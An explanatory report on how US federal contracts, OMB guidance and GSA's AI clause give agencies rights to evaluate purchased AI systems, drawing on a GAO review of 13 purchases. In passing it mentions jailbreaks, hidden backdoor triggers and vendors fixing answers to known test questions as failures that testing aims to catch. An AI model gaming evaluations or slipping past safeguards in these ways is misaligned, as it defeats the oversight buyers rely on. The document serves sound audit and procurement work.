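# Contract terms that let governments independently evaluate the AI systems they buy

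## What a buyer needs in order to test an AI system

Governments buy most of their AI from private companies. The seller, or another company further up the supply chain, usually runs the model on its own servers, decides when to update it and holds most of the information about how it works. A public agency that wants to know whether the product gives correct answers, treats people fairly or resists misuse can rely on the seller's claims or arrange an independent evaluation. In an independent evaluation, the buyer, or someone the buyer chooses, designs, runs and judges the tests. The agency's power to arrange one depends largely on the contract, because US purchasing rules give buyers of commercial software few testing rights by default.

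### The stages of a purchase

Suppose a US federal benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions about eligibility, deadlines and appeals. It buys one from an integrator, a company that assembles products from other firms' parts. The integrator pays a developer for access to a large language model. It then adds written instructions, a tool that searches the agency's rulebook and a filter for unsuitable answers, and sells the combined system as a service. The agency has no contract with the developer.

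Before the agency awards a contract, its testers need a web page or programming interface where they can enter their own questions. A sales demonstration is a poor substitute because the seller picks the questions. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), instructed agencies to test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and to consider testing on government networks. The testers also need to know which version they are testing so they can later check whether the agency received the same one. They need a description of the product's parts, a log of what any search tool retrieved during the trial, the seller's permission to attack the system, and enough time to repeat a test that went wrong.

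The agency has to write these needs into the contract when it makes the award, because it will rarely have as much bargaining power again. Vought's memorandum requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the product regularly, for instance every quarter or twice a year, and requires vendors to provide the necessary access and time. It exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems. The agency must use test data that it defines itself. The data should resemble real use and be hidden from the vendor, who could otherwise correct the system's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault.

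Once the contract is awarded and the chatbot is talking to claimants, its logs become the best evidence of what it does. Testers need records of real conversations, each tied to the version that produced it. They also need notice of updates and continuing permission for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. A contract can require a change notice, fix the version until the agency agrees to move (version pinning), or keep old and new versions running side by side for comparison (an evaluation window). Vought encouraged agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor roll back to the old one if it fails. Somebody must also keep the conversation records after the contract ends, because a claimant may appeal a decision months after the service has closed.

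### The model and the production system

Claimants interact with the production system, which includes the model and its instructions, filters and data sources. The developer's published test scores usually describe only the bare model. If the search tool retrieves last year's income limits, even an excellent model will give a fluent but wrong answer. The production system can also be safer than the bare model. For example, the model might explain how to falsify a claim, but the integrator's filter blocks the answer.

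The research group TAIRC argues in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* that an agency should keep a dated record of the exact configuration it tested, including the model version, hosting, system instructions, search tool, connected data and any intermediary that can alter the output. A change to the instructions, a filter or a data source can invalidate earlier results while the product's name stays the same. Getting this information through an integrator is harder than getting it from a developer. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), OMB officials acknowledged in a memorandum on language models that what a vendor can disclose depends on its place in the supply chain and its relationship with the developer.

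*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole from a test of one part. The paper is about auditing the leading AI developers, but the error is, if anything, easier to make in procurement, where several companies each control a part.

Testing only the production system also has a drawback. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a tester cannot tell whether the model refused or the filter blocked the request, and so cannot predict what will happen when the integrator loosens the filter. To find out, an agency needs to run the same questions with the filter on and off, which requires the integrator's cooperation and perhaps the developer's.

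### What different levels of access reveal

Researchers sort access by how far into the system a tester can see. The table follows the scheme in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), where "outside-the-box" refers to the documents and other background material in the middle row. For a buyer's purposes, logs of real use belong in the same row.

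| Access | What a tester can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs only | Run sets of test questions; attack by hand or by automated trial and error | Causes of failures; failures that no test input happens to trigger |
| Documents and logs | Check data, methods and the vendor's own results; reconstruct real incidents | Behavior that nobody tested or recorded |
| White-box: weights and internal computations | Compute attacks from the model's internals; study what it represents; retrain it to expose dormant abilities | How the surrounding product behaves in daily use |

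Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior. A tester who has them can calculate how each small change to an input would push the output toward a failure, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing relies too much on guesswork. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They miss jailbreaks (phrasings that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behavior). If testers put 1,000 randomly chosen, typical claimant questions to the chatbot and see no serious error, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3 in 1,000. On a million questions a year, that could still mean up to 3,000 serious errors. The estimate also covers only typical questions, not what a determined attacker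 could get out of the system.

White-box access can provide evidence that questioning a model cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box tester worried that the system panders to liberals or conservatives can only collect examples and look for slanted answers. A tester with white-box access can check whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still immature.

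A working algorithm auditor disagreed with nearly all of this in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The auditor argued that an auditor's job is to establish whether a system is harming people, and that the engineers who will fix it should find the cause. A good black-box audit uses all the historical data available to examine how the system treated actual people, so it doesn't depend on hunches about inputs. On this view, a system's internal reasoning doesn't matter if it keeps passing a well-designed battery of discrimination tests.

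Conversation records can answer much of what a benefits agency wants to know, such as whether Spanish-speaking claimants get worse answers than English speakers. But an auditor has to get those records from a willing company or through a regulator that requires them, and an agency without a contractual right to its logs could not use this method. No records of real use exist before the contract is awarded, and after a model update the old records describe a different system. The case for white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, is stronger where one rare failure would do serious harm or where the buyer suspects a hidden trigger, because past conversations would not reveal either.

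Both camps agree that a tester must at least be able to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and because their answers show how they would behave in practice. The answers show this only if the tester queries the version that the public will use.

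*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as separate from how deeply a tester can examine a model, so generous access can still be of little use if it lasts four days. Apollo Research, a private testing group, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that with three weeks or less, testers can usually catch obvious weaknesses but lack time to design new tests or re-run failed ones. Limits on the number of queries cause similar problems, because small samples give imprecise results. These findings concern tests for dangerous capabilities in new models. A benefits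 chatbot needs different tests, but its testers also need time to design new ones.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which relate auditors' access to the confidence their findings can support. At the lowest, a small team works for a few weeks, typically through an ordinary programming interface, and accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. The team can find obvious failures, but not deliberate concealment or abilities that take skill to draw out. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and check that the system they examined is the one in use. For a government buyer, that check may be more useful than examining the model's weights.

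A clause promising "grey-box access" could mean two different things, so a buyer does better to list the items covered. Casper and colleagues, like Charnock and colleagues, use the term for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs, system instructions, document stores and records of the tools a system used, with no view of the internals. According to that paper, a company that deploys someone else's model typically holds this second set of items. In the imagined purchase, that company is the integrator, the only one the agency has a contract with.

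### How a buyer acquires the right to test

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most US federal purchases. Under *12.212 Computer software* (2026), agencies buy commercial software under the licenses that sellers usually offer the public, to the extent that those licenses satisfy federal law and the government's needs. Sellers generally don't have to provide technical information that they don't give other customers, and the government has only the rights in the license. Defense purchases follow a similar default under *227.7202-1 Policy*.

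A rewritten FAR keeps this rule. Under the new Part 12 in *FAR Overhaul*, agencies still rely on the contractor to do all the inspection and testing a commercial service needs before the contractor presents it for acceptance. Agencies already apply the new text through class deviations, which are authorized departures from the regulations for whole classes of contracts. Formal rulemaking began only on June 23, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*.

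An agency may still bargain for more. A customary license has to satisfy the government's needs, so an agency that lists independent evaluation among its needs can argue that a license without it falls short. Standard terms may also already include some testing rights. The Environmental Protection Agency's version, *1552.312-4 Contract terms and conditions* (2021), reserves the right to "inspect or test" whatever the contractor tenders for acceptance. That right is better suited to products that stay the same after delivery than to a hosted model, which may change many times after the agency has accepted it. *12.402 Acceptance*, in the older FAR text, addresses part of this problem by describing the standard acceptance term as generally appropriate for noncomplex products and allowing other procedures for complex ones.

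How much room an agency has to negotiate depends on its buying route. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, compares the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

- In a commercial purchase, the vendor's standard terms are the starting point, and additional rights often cost extra.
- If the AI arrives as an upgrade to office software that the agency already licenses, better terms mean reopening the whole enterprise deal.
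- Agencies that order from the catalog of the General Services Administration (GSA), which has drafted a standard AI clause of its own, inherit whatever GSA negotiated.
- A fully negotiated procurement gives the most latitude within the FAR, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI.
- Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon has used with four leading AI developers, fall outside the FAR, so the terms are whatever the parties settle on.

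The last route could produce the strongest testing rights or none at all.

When an agency buys an AI system through an integrator, its contract binds the integrator but not the developer, who controls the model and its updates. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to impose a term on its own suppliers. US rules require contractors to pass only a short list of clauses to commercial subcontractors, and an agency may add to that list only to reflect statutes specific to it. The agency can still make the integrator responsible for providing test access and leave it to secure the developer's agreement, but the integrator may be a small customer of a very large company and unable to do so.

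A right to use a system is also different from a right to evaluate it. A license to use the chatbot lets the agency send it claimants' questions and act on the answers. An evaluator wants to send thousands of questions designed to make it fail, perhaps through an outside laboratory, and then show the results to other officials. A license can forbid all of this by limiting query volume, banning the circumvention of safeguards, restricting who may hold an account or requiring confidentiality. The ban on circumventing safeguards matters most for red-teaming, and outside testers need their own legal protection. Broad permission for "any lawful use" widens the purposes a system may serve but doesn't give anyone a stable version or a log. An audit clause may not be enough either, since a right to inspect the vendor's records may not include a right to query the system.

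### Why vendors limit access

The most serious objection is that anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given suitable hardware, without paying for it and without the developer's safeguards. Less complete access carries some of the same risk. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities it returns. Developers also worry about trade secrets in their training data and methods, and about evaluators who work for several competing companies and carry know-how between them. A leaked report on how to defeat a safety filter could also help attackers.

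Developers may also refuse access to protect their other customers. A developer that serves thousands of organizations from shared servers cannot open its logs to one of them without exposing the rest, whose contracts may promise confidentiality. Companies often refuse simply because access takes work. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a long evaluation can delay a release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also describes companies becoming more restrictive about their data and designs as competition grows.

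Casper and colleagues acknowledge the security risk but think developers can manage it. A developer can let testers run white-box methods through an interface that never releases the weights, or bring them to a secure room on its premises, with confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. But building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem. Brundage and colleagues report a trial, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, of protected hardware that lets each side keep its secrets from the other. So far the trial has covered only small systems that were not in production. Another proposal is weight escrow, in which a third party holds the weights under agreed conditions.

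OMB has sided with the vendors on weights. Its later memorandum, as TAIRC notes, advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose them. The security argument applies much less to the other items a tester needs, because a thief would gain nothing from a version number, the agency's own conversation logs or another two weeks of querying.

A small agency may be unable to afford to test even one chatbot, though that should cost far less than auditing a leading developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. Vought's memorandum lets an agency have the vendor run the tests, provided that the agency monitors them closely and gets results detailed enough, if practicable, for someone else to reproduce. This is cheaper for the agency, but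 it gives the vendor a say in what the tests look for.

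## Thirteen US federal AI purchases and the guidance meant to improve them

Most federal AI contracts are not public, so outsiders can rarely tell whether agencies negotiate the testing rights they need. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 purchases. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. The Defense Department made four of the purchases, the Department of Homeland Security four, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) three, and GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, two.

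GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety. They include face matching at airports, seizure detection for veterans and targeting for combat vehicles, and cover both custom and off-the-shelf products. The auditors found the civilian cases mainly through public inventories and news reports, and the military ones through a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. A sample chosen this way can't show how common a problem is across the government. GAO also reports that all five agencies it consulted (the fifth was the Commerce Department) had trouble with testing, contract terms and data rights. But the auditors first picked out the problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked that all five shared them, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

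The individual purchases are more informative because, in several cases, officials named a missing contract term and said what they could not do without it. However, GAO describes the contracts without quoting their clauses, and many details come from officials' accounts.

### Missing terms in civilian purchases

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, used aerial photographs and a vendor's image-analysis system to assess building damage after disasters. FEMA did not secure certain data rights when it awarded the contract. Officials told GAO that this prevented them from sharing the model's outputs with other federal agencies or state governments.

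The restriction also made the system harder to evaluate. FEMA's staff had noticed that the model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. State officials could have checked the results by sending someone to look at the buildings if the contract had given FEMA the right to share outputs with any government body responding to the disaster.

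FEMA's other purchase in the sample used generative AI to help draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce the damage from future disasters. FEMA could not meet its deadlines by awarding a new contract, so it ordered the tool through an existing one. (VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the ordinary regulations can take two years to award.) The existing contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features.

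More agencies may soon be in FEMA's position. GAO notes that in July 2025 OMB directed agencies to consolidate their purchasing through GSA, whose shared contracts come with negotiated prices and standard terms. Whoever drafts a shared contract in effect decides how much testing many buyers can do.

GSA was buying software to track building maintenance when the vendor offered a customer support chatbot as an extra, which GSA accepted although it had not asked for one. Because GSA had written no requirement for a chatbot, it had no agreed standard to test this one against. GAO warns that accepting AI without terms written for it increases the risk of problems from model drift, in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

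### Project Maven and its data rights

Vague requirements caused a different problem at Project Maven, a military system that searches imagery for potential targets for people to assess. The Defense Department first funded Maven without clear written requirements because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. The program depended on weekly deliveries from vendors. But officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the program GAO reviewed, found they could not hold vendors to those deliveries because the contracts lacked clear requirements.

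A buyer in that position can measure a model's accuracy, find it poor, and still have no remedy. NGA is now adding metrics and model performance requirements before it awards follow-on contracts. It has also awarded small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger purchases.

Maven's officials also had trouble deciding which data rights to seek. Data rights are the government's permissions to use, copy and share what a contractor delivers. GAO explains that they can depend on how the parties developed and funded the item, whether it is commercial, and what the data is for. Defense contracts for noncommercial software traditionally use these main categories:

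- **Unlimited rights** usually apply when the government paid for all the development. It may use the software for any purpose and give it to anyone.
- **Government purpose rights** usually apply when the government and the company shared the cost. The government may pass the software to another company for government work, but not for commercial use.
- **Restricted rights** usually apply when the company paid for everything. With narrow exceptions, the software stays inside the government. For technical data such as drawings and manuals, the equivalent category is limited rights.
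- **Specially negotiated rights** are whatever the two sides agree on instead.

Commercial software generally comes under the seller's own license. GAO does not report which categories Maven's contracts used.

The category can determine who may test a model. Under government purpose rights, NGA could give a vendor's software to an independent laboratory or a rival company to assess, but under restricted rights it would often need the vendor's consent. The categories also predate modern AI. A single image-recognition product may combine code that a company wrote at its own expense, weights that it trained with public money and photographs that the government already owned, so a carefully written contract assigns rights to each part separately. The contract also has to require the vendor to deliver the weights, because even a broad right to use them is worth little if the government never receives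 them.

NGA held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and program managers to work out contract language. Their stated aim was to keep future purchases competitive, but a right to show the software to another company would also help with testing. Later Maven contracts included more specific terms on data ownership, though officials told GAO afterward that they still needed more training on intellectual property clauses for AI. Some officials in the more established programs advised prioritizing data ownership over algorithm ownership. This advice also makes sense for evaluators, because they can test every later model against a well-labeled set of images.

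### Purchases with testing built in

GSA was more deliberate about USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to generative AI models from several companies. It has been running a suite of reliability tests on the products before awarding multi-year contracts. It also tests the leading models' performance over time, partly to learn whether a new version justifies its often much higher price.

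GAO does not mention a clause that gives GSA the right to run these tests. GSA's advantage seems to be that it tests before making a long commitment and can give the business to a competitor. The contract terms that GAO does describe set out who owns the data and limit vendors' access to records of users' chats. If that limit covers GSA's own test sessions, it would also help keep the test questions hidden from vendors.

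The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides AI infrastructure for use across the department, includes a contract for test and evaluation services. Such a contract provides skilled testers, but it cannot require a model's vendor to give them access to the model, so the vendor's own license must include that requirement.

The clearest case in the sample of an assessment changing a decision involves SoKat, a VA tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that staff could alert crisis responders. VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, after concluding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GAO does not say how VA made the comparison or whether any contract term helped.

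Testing rights are of little use to an agency without people who can exercise them. VA officials had too few technical experts and struggled to write effective criteria for choosing the vendor of a system that helps to assess veterans' benefit claims. They also found VA's standard AI contract language out of date and its security terms too weak for the program. At Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, a shortage of data scientists and security specialists delayed work on a tool that detects unusual network activity. For its NIPRGPT chatbot, the Air Force used an agreement with the Wright Brothers Institute to get expert advice on assessing technology. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist, because AI services are so varied and complex.

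### What the White House guidance requires

OMB has issued three memoranda on these questions since 2024. It issued the first, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), under the Biden administration, and Vought's memorandum of April 2025 replaced it. The third, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed in December and adds requirements for large language models. President Trump had ordered the December guidance in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

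The memoranda instruct agencies, so a vendor owes an agency access or documents only when a contract requires them. In the table, "mandatory" means that agencies "must" include the term or obtain the item, often with a qualifier such as "where applicable". "Recommended" means that they "should" do so or are "encouraged" to.

| Term | September 2024 | April 2025 | December 2025 (language models) |
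|---|---|---|---|
| Regular evaluation by the agency | Mandatory for AI affecting rights or safety | Mandatory | No new term |
| Access and time for tests, or detailed results from the vendor's own tests | Mandatory for AI affecting rights or safety; names outside testers | Mandatory; silent on outside testers | No new term |
| No ban on disclosing test results | Mandatory for AI affecting rights or safety | Mandatory for internal disclosure only | No new term |
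| Documents from the vendor | Test and red-teaming records mandatory for general-purpose generative AI | Description of the vendor's test procedures mandatory | Request for four basic items mandatory; further items optional |
| Notice of new AI features | Recommended | Agencies "should consider" it | Agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures |
| Performance standards or rollback for new versions | Agencies "should consider" them | Recommended | No new term |
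| Prompt reports of serious incidents | Mandatory where practicable for AI affecting rights or safety, normally within 72 hours | No term | No term |

Vought also requires agencies to test products before the award, although GAO's summary table lists this among the things agencies "are encouraged" to do.

The 2024 rules had little time to take effect. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to make contracts for AI affecting rights or safety comply. For other AI, the 2024 memorandum was to cover solicitations (requests for bids) from March 23, 2025. Vought's memorandum rescinded it on April 3, 2025, although GAO dates its end to an executive order of January 2025.

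Vought kept the core of the testing rules and made regular evaluation a mandatory term for AI contracts in general. The 2024 memorandum had required it only for AI that affected people's rights or safety. But the 2024 memorandum also expressly required access for people testing on the agency's behalf, while the 2025 text refers only to agencies completing their own evaluations. An agency may still negotiate access for an outside laboratory, but it can no longer cite an explicit OMB requirement.

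The narrower disclosure rule could matter just as much. Under the 2025 text, contracts must not stop agencies from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tests or the results. "Internally" might mean within one agency or across the federal government. On either reading, a vendor could still insist on a clause that keeps test results from the public or from a state government considering the same product.

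The notice term is the weakest of those that survived. Agencies need only consider, "where relevant", requiring notice of new "AI enhancements, features, or components". That wording may not cover an unannounced update to a model already in service. The April memorandum also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors that suggest text. GSA's maintenance chatbot might fall within that exception if the underlying software is widely available and the chatbot is not its main function.

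GAO's cases can't show whether the April 2025 memorandum works, because the agencies awarded all 44 contracts and agreements before it was issued. It applies to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to options exercised after that date to extend older contracts. The memorandum would not have applied to Maven anyway, because NGA is an intelligence agency.

The December memorandum is mainly about documents. When an agency invites bids for a language model, it must request the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary that typically covers training, known risks and test scores), user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the two principles. It may also request the system's instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and details of any controls that a reseller or integrator has added. The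 last of these would be especially useful to the benefits agency imagined earlier, which buys through an integrator.

All of this helps a tester decide what to examine, but it doesn't let the tester query the system. The emphasis on documents comes partly from the executive order, which instructed OMB to let vendors show their neutrality through disclosures and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the December memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency can still use its rights under the April memorandum to run its own bias tests, but the December memorandum doesn't require it to. OMB tells agencies to amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend, so a contract with years left to run could stay unchanged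 for much of that time.

The December memorandum is backed by stronger penalties than Vought's April memorandum, which sets no comparable penalty for a vendor that refuses to allow tests. OMB advises agencies to make the disclosure requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The executive order also requires contracts to charge the vendor for decommissioning a model if the agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. GSA's draft standard clause would write the principles into contracts, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. The December memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

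### Why agencies kept no record of which terms worked

FEMA learned from bad experience to secure data rights when it awards a contract, and Maven's staff learned to write performance requirements into contracts. Other agencies could have applied both lessons if someone had written them down and shared them. Vought's April 2025 memorandum directed GSA to build an online repository for this purpose within 200 days, by October 20, 2025. Agencies "should" contribute tools and good practices, which may include standard contract clauses and negotiated prices.

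GAO found that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA had little ready to contribute, because none of them was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. Officials said their departments' policies did not require it, and GAO confirmed this by reviewing the policies, although some described the practice as valuable. In 2022 the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy assigned staff to prepare a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025.

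The missing requirement is probably only part of the explanation. These agencies were also short of people who understood AI, and writing up a finished purchase takes time away from starting the next one. VA officials told GAO that they had not documented what they learned from SoKat, which GAO calls a missed opportunity because VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. FEMA did not record the accuracy feedback it gave its image-analysis vendor, and then continued with that vendor for another 12 months. Homeland Security has since retired both FEMA tools, so the staff who remember their faults may move on before anyone records those faults. Officials at the agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and would welcome contract terms that another agency had already vetted.

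GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect lessons, including good contract clauses, and send them to the repository. All four agreed. Homeland Security promised in its letter to GAO to update its purchasing guide by July 31, 2026, and VA set a target of August 1. GSA wrote that it had a plan, and the Defense Department gave no date. In late April 2026, only two weeks after publication, GAO listed all four recommendations as open, meaning that it had not yet confirmed any action.

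The agencies had already had a chance to fix this when they updated their purchasing policies, which the April 2025 memorandum required them to do by December 29, 2025. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) announced a new directive for that date. GAO stopped checking the policies in September, so it could not consider those updates. But when Homeland Security and VA replied to GAO in early 2026, they still described collecting lessons as future work, which suggests that their December updates had not dealt with it. The repository was also short of material. In its December memorandum, OMB promised that GSA's sample terms on AI transparency would appear there "when available".

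Only executive branch agencies can use the repository that Vought ordered. Even if it were full, a state government negotiating with a federal agency's vendor could not look up the clause that the agency had used. The 2024 memorandum had encouraged agencies to share such material publicly where possible, so that vendors would know what to expect.

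## The US government's standard AI clause and its right to run tests

GSA now has an AI clause that contracting officers must insert, so nobody needs to find it in a repository. The clause, number 552.239-7001 in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSA's supplement to the FAR), applies to GSA's own contracts, including the catalog from which other agencies order. It gives the government a right to run automated tests on the language models it buys. GSA rewrote the clause twice between March and September 2026. Most of the changes eased the burden on vendors, but GSA kept the testing right.

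### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6 in connection with a planned update of its catalog, formally the Multiple Award Schedule, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA delayed the rollout after the draft was poorly received. On June 17 it published a revised draft limited to language models. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3. GSA received more than 75 over the summer, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

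GSA announced the final version on September 28, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which let it put off formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, so an old contract with years left to run may never include it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives November 6 as the date GSA had set for adding the clause to the catalog contracts. GSA still has to complete that rulemaking, with another round of comments, and can rescind the clause in the meantime.

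The table compares the main terms. Much of the June wording is public in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group of government vendors. The group quoted the draft paragraph by paragraph and objected to most of it.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI capability | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
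| Government tests | At any time, on the system as deployed | Kept | Automated assessments of "the LLM" (large language model) |
| Documents on request | Seven categories | Twelve categories, with trade secrets exempt | Still required |
| Factual accuracy | Vendor must make "commercial efforts" | Model "must be truthful" | Vendor must use "reasonable efforts" |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Same | "At any time" |
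| Vendor's liability for decommissioning | No cap | Cap set by each contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |
| Suppliers' duties | Vendor answers for all of its AI suppliers | Four sets of duties, one for each type of supplier | Passed on only to subcontractors that handle government data |

Will quotes the final wording on assessments, suspension and factual answers, but does not report what happened to five other terms: the duty to supply testing interfaces, the secrecy of the government's benchmarks, the records of a system's intermediate steps, the exemption for trade secrets, and the list of paragraphs that an individual order may change. An agency that wants to rely on any of these terms should check whether its own contract includes it.

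### The right to run tests

The March draft let the government assess a system "as deployed and configured for government users", at any time and with "its own benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. This right was strong because it covered the whole production system and let the agency test without notice, so the vendor could not prepare. The evaluation was also fully independent, because the government chose the questions and scored the answers. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft kept unannounced assessments with the government's own benchmarks.

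In the final clause the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". The change from "AI system" to "LLM" may matter because GSA's March draft defined a large language model as a type of generative AI model, separately from the system around it. If a contract's definition covers only the model, a vendor could offer the agency a bare model on a test server and argue that the testing right excludes the filter and the search tool. The scope of the final clause suggests a broader reading, since it expressly covers chatbots, agentic systems (which carry out tasks in several steps) and office tools. An agency could prevent the vendor's argument by stating in its order that the tests apply to the configured product.

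The word "automated" also limits the right to run tests. It clearly covers a script that sends thousands of eligibility questions and scores the replies, but it may not cover a person who spends two days trying to make the chatbot misbehave. That kind of red-teaming needs separate permission.

To run automated tests, an agency needs a way to send questions automatically. A chat window built into an office program may not provide one, and typing in 5,000 questions by hand is impractical. The March draft therefore required vendors to provide "tools and interfaces" for running benchmarks automatically on the production system. If GSA dropped that requirement, two later terms might help, though neither is about testing. The June draft required documented programming interfaces "sufficient for Government integration and data export", but only where the service already uses such interfaces. According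 to Wiley, the final clause requires a contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the agency configures the model.

The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor, including click-through terms and license limits that the vendor could otherwise cite against a tester. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to limit the override to terms on the security and confidentiality of government data, but the final clause has no such limit. However, the override binds only the company that signed the contract. If the benefits agency's tests break the developer's usage limits, the developer can still enforce those limits against the integrator.

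### Keeping the test questions secret

Tests of a hosted model are hard to keep secret from the vendor because every question passes through its servers. GSA's March draft dealt with this by classifying the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as Government Data. The vendor could not train any model on Government Data, had to keep its staff from reading it except where strictly necessary, and had to delete it when the contract ended. The government did not have to reveal its questions or methods, and could choose whether to share results.

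Vendors reasonably complained about this, because a company that hears only that its model failed 212 questions out of 1,000 does not know what to fix. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft required the government to disclose enough for the contractor to correct an alleged performance problem. The benefits agency could do this without ruining the benchmark by telling the integrator that the chatbot gets appeal deadlines wrong, showing it ten of the failed questions, and keeping the rest secret to test whether the repair worked.

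### Documents, logs and intermediate steps

All three versions require the vendor to give the government documents on request. The March draft's list included system cards, the system's decision-making logic, the vendor's methods of testing for bias, known limitations, performance metrics, and any other information the government needs to evaluate the system. But the vendor had to provide only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so one that had never measured its chatbot's accuracy in Spanish would not have had to do so for the government.

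In June GSA lengthened the list but added an exemption for source code, weights and trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) counted the exemption among the draft's key protections for contractors. GSA probably kept it, given that most of its later changes also favored vendors. The exemption matters less for weights than for other material, because no version of the clause entitled the government to weights. Exempting trade secrets is more troublesome, because a company could apply that label to its system instructions or its internal test results, which an evaluator would want to read.

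The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected for a different reason. Most of its members who sell AI build on other companies' models, so they lack much of the information GSA wanted, such as training records, which only the developer has. The group asked GSA to require only information in the contractor's possession or control, and noted that a contractor can document its own instructions, its tests of the search tool and its samples of the output. Those items would be valuable to the benefits agency because the developer's published documents do not cover them, but under this proposal nobody would have to explain the model itself to the agency.

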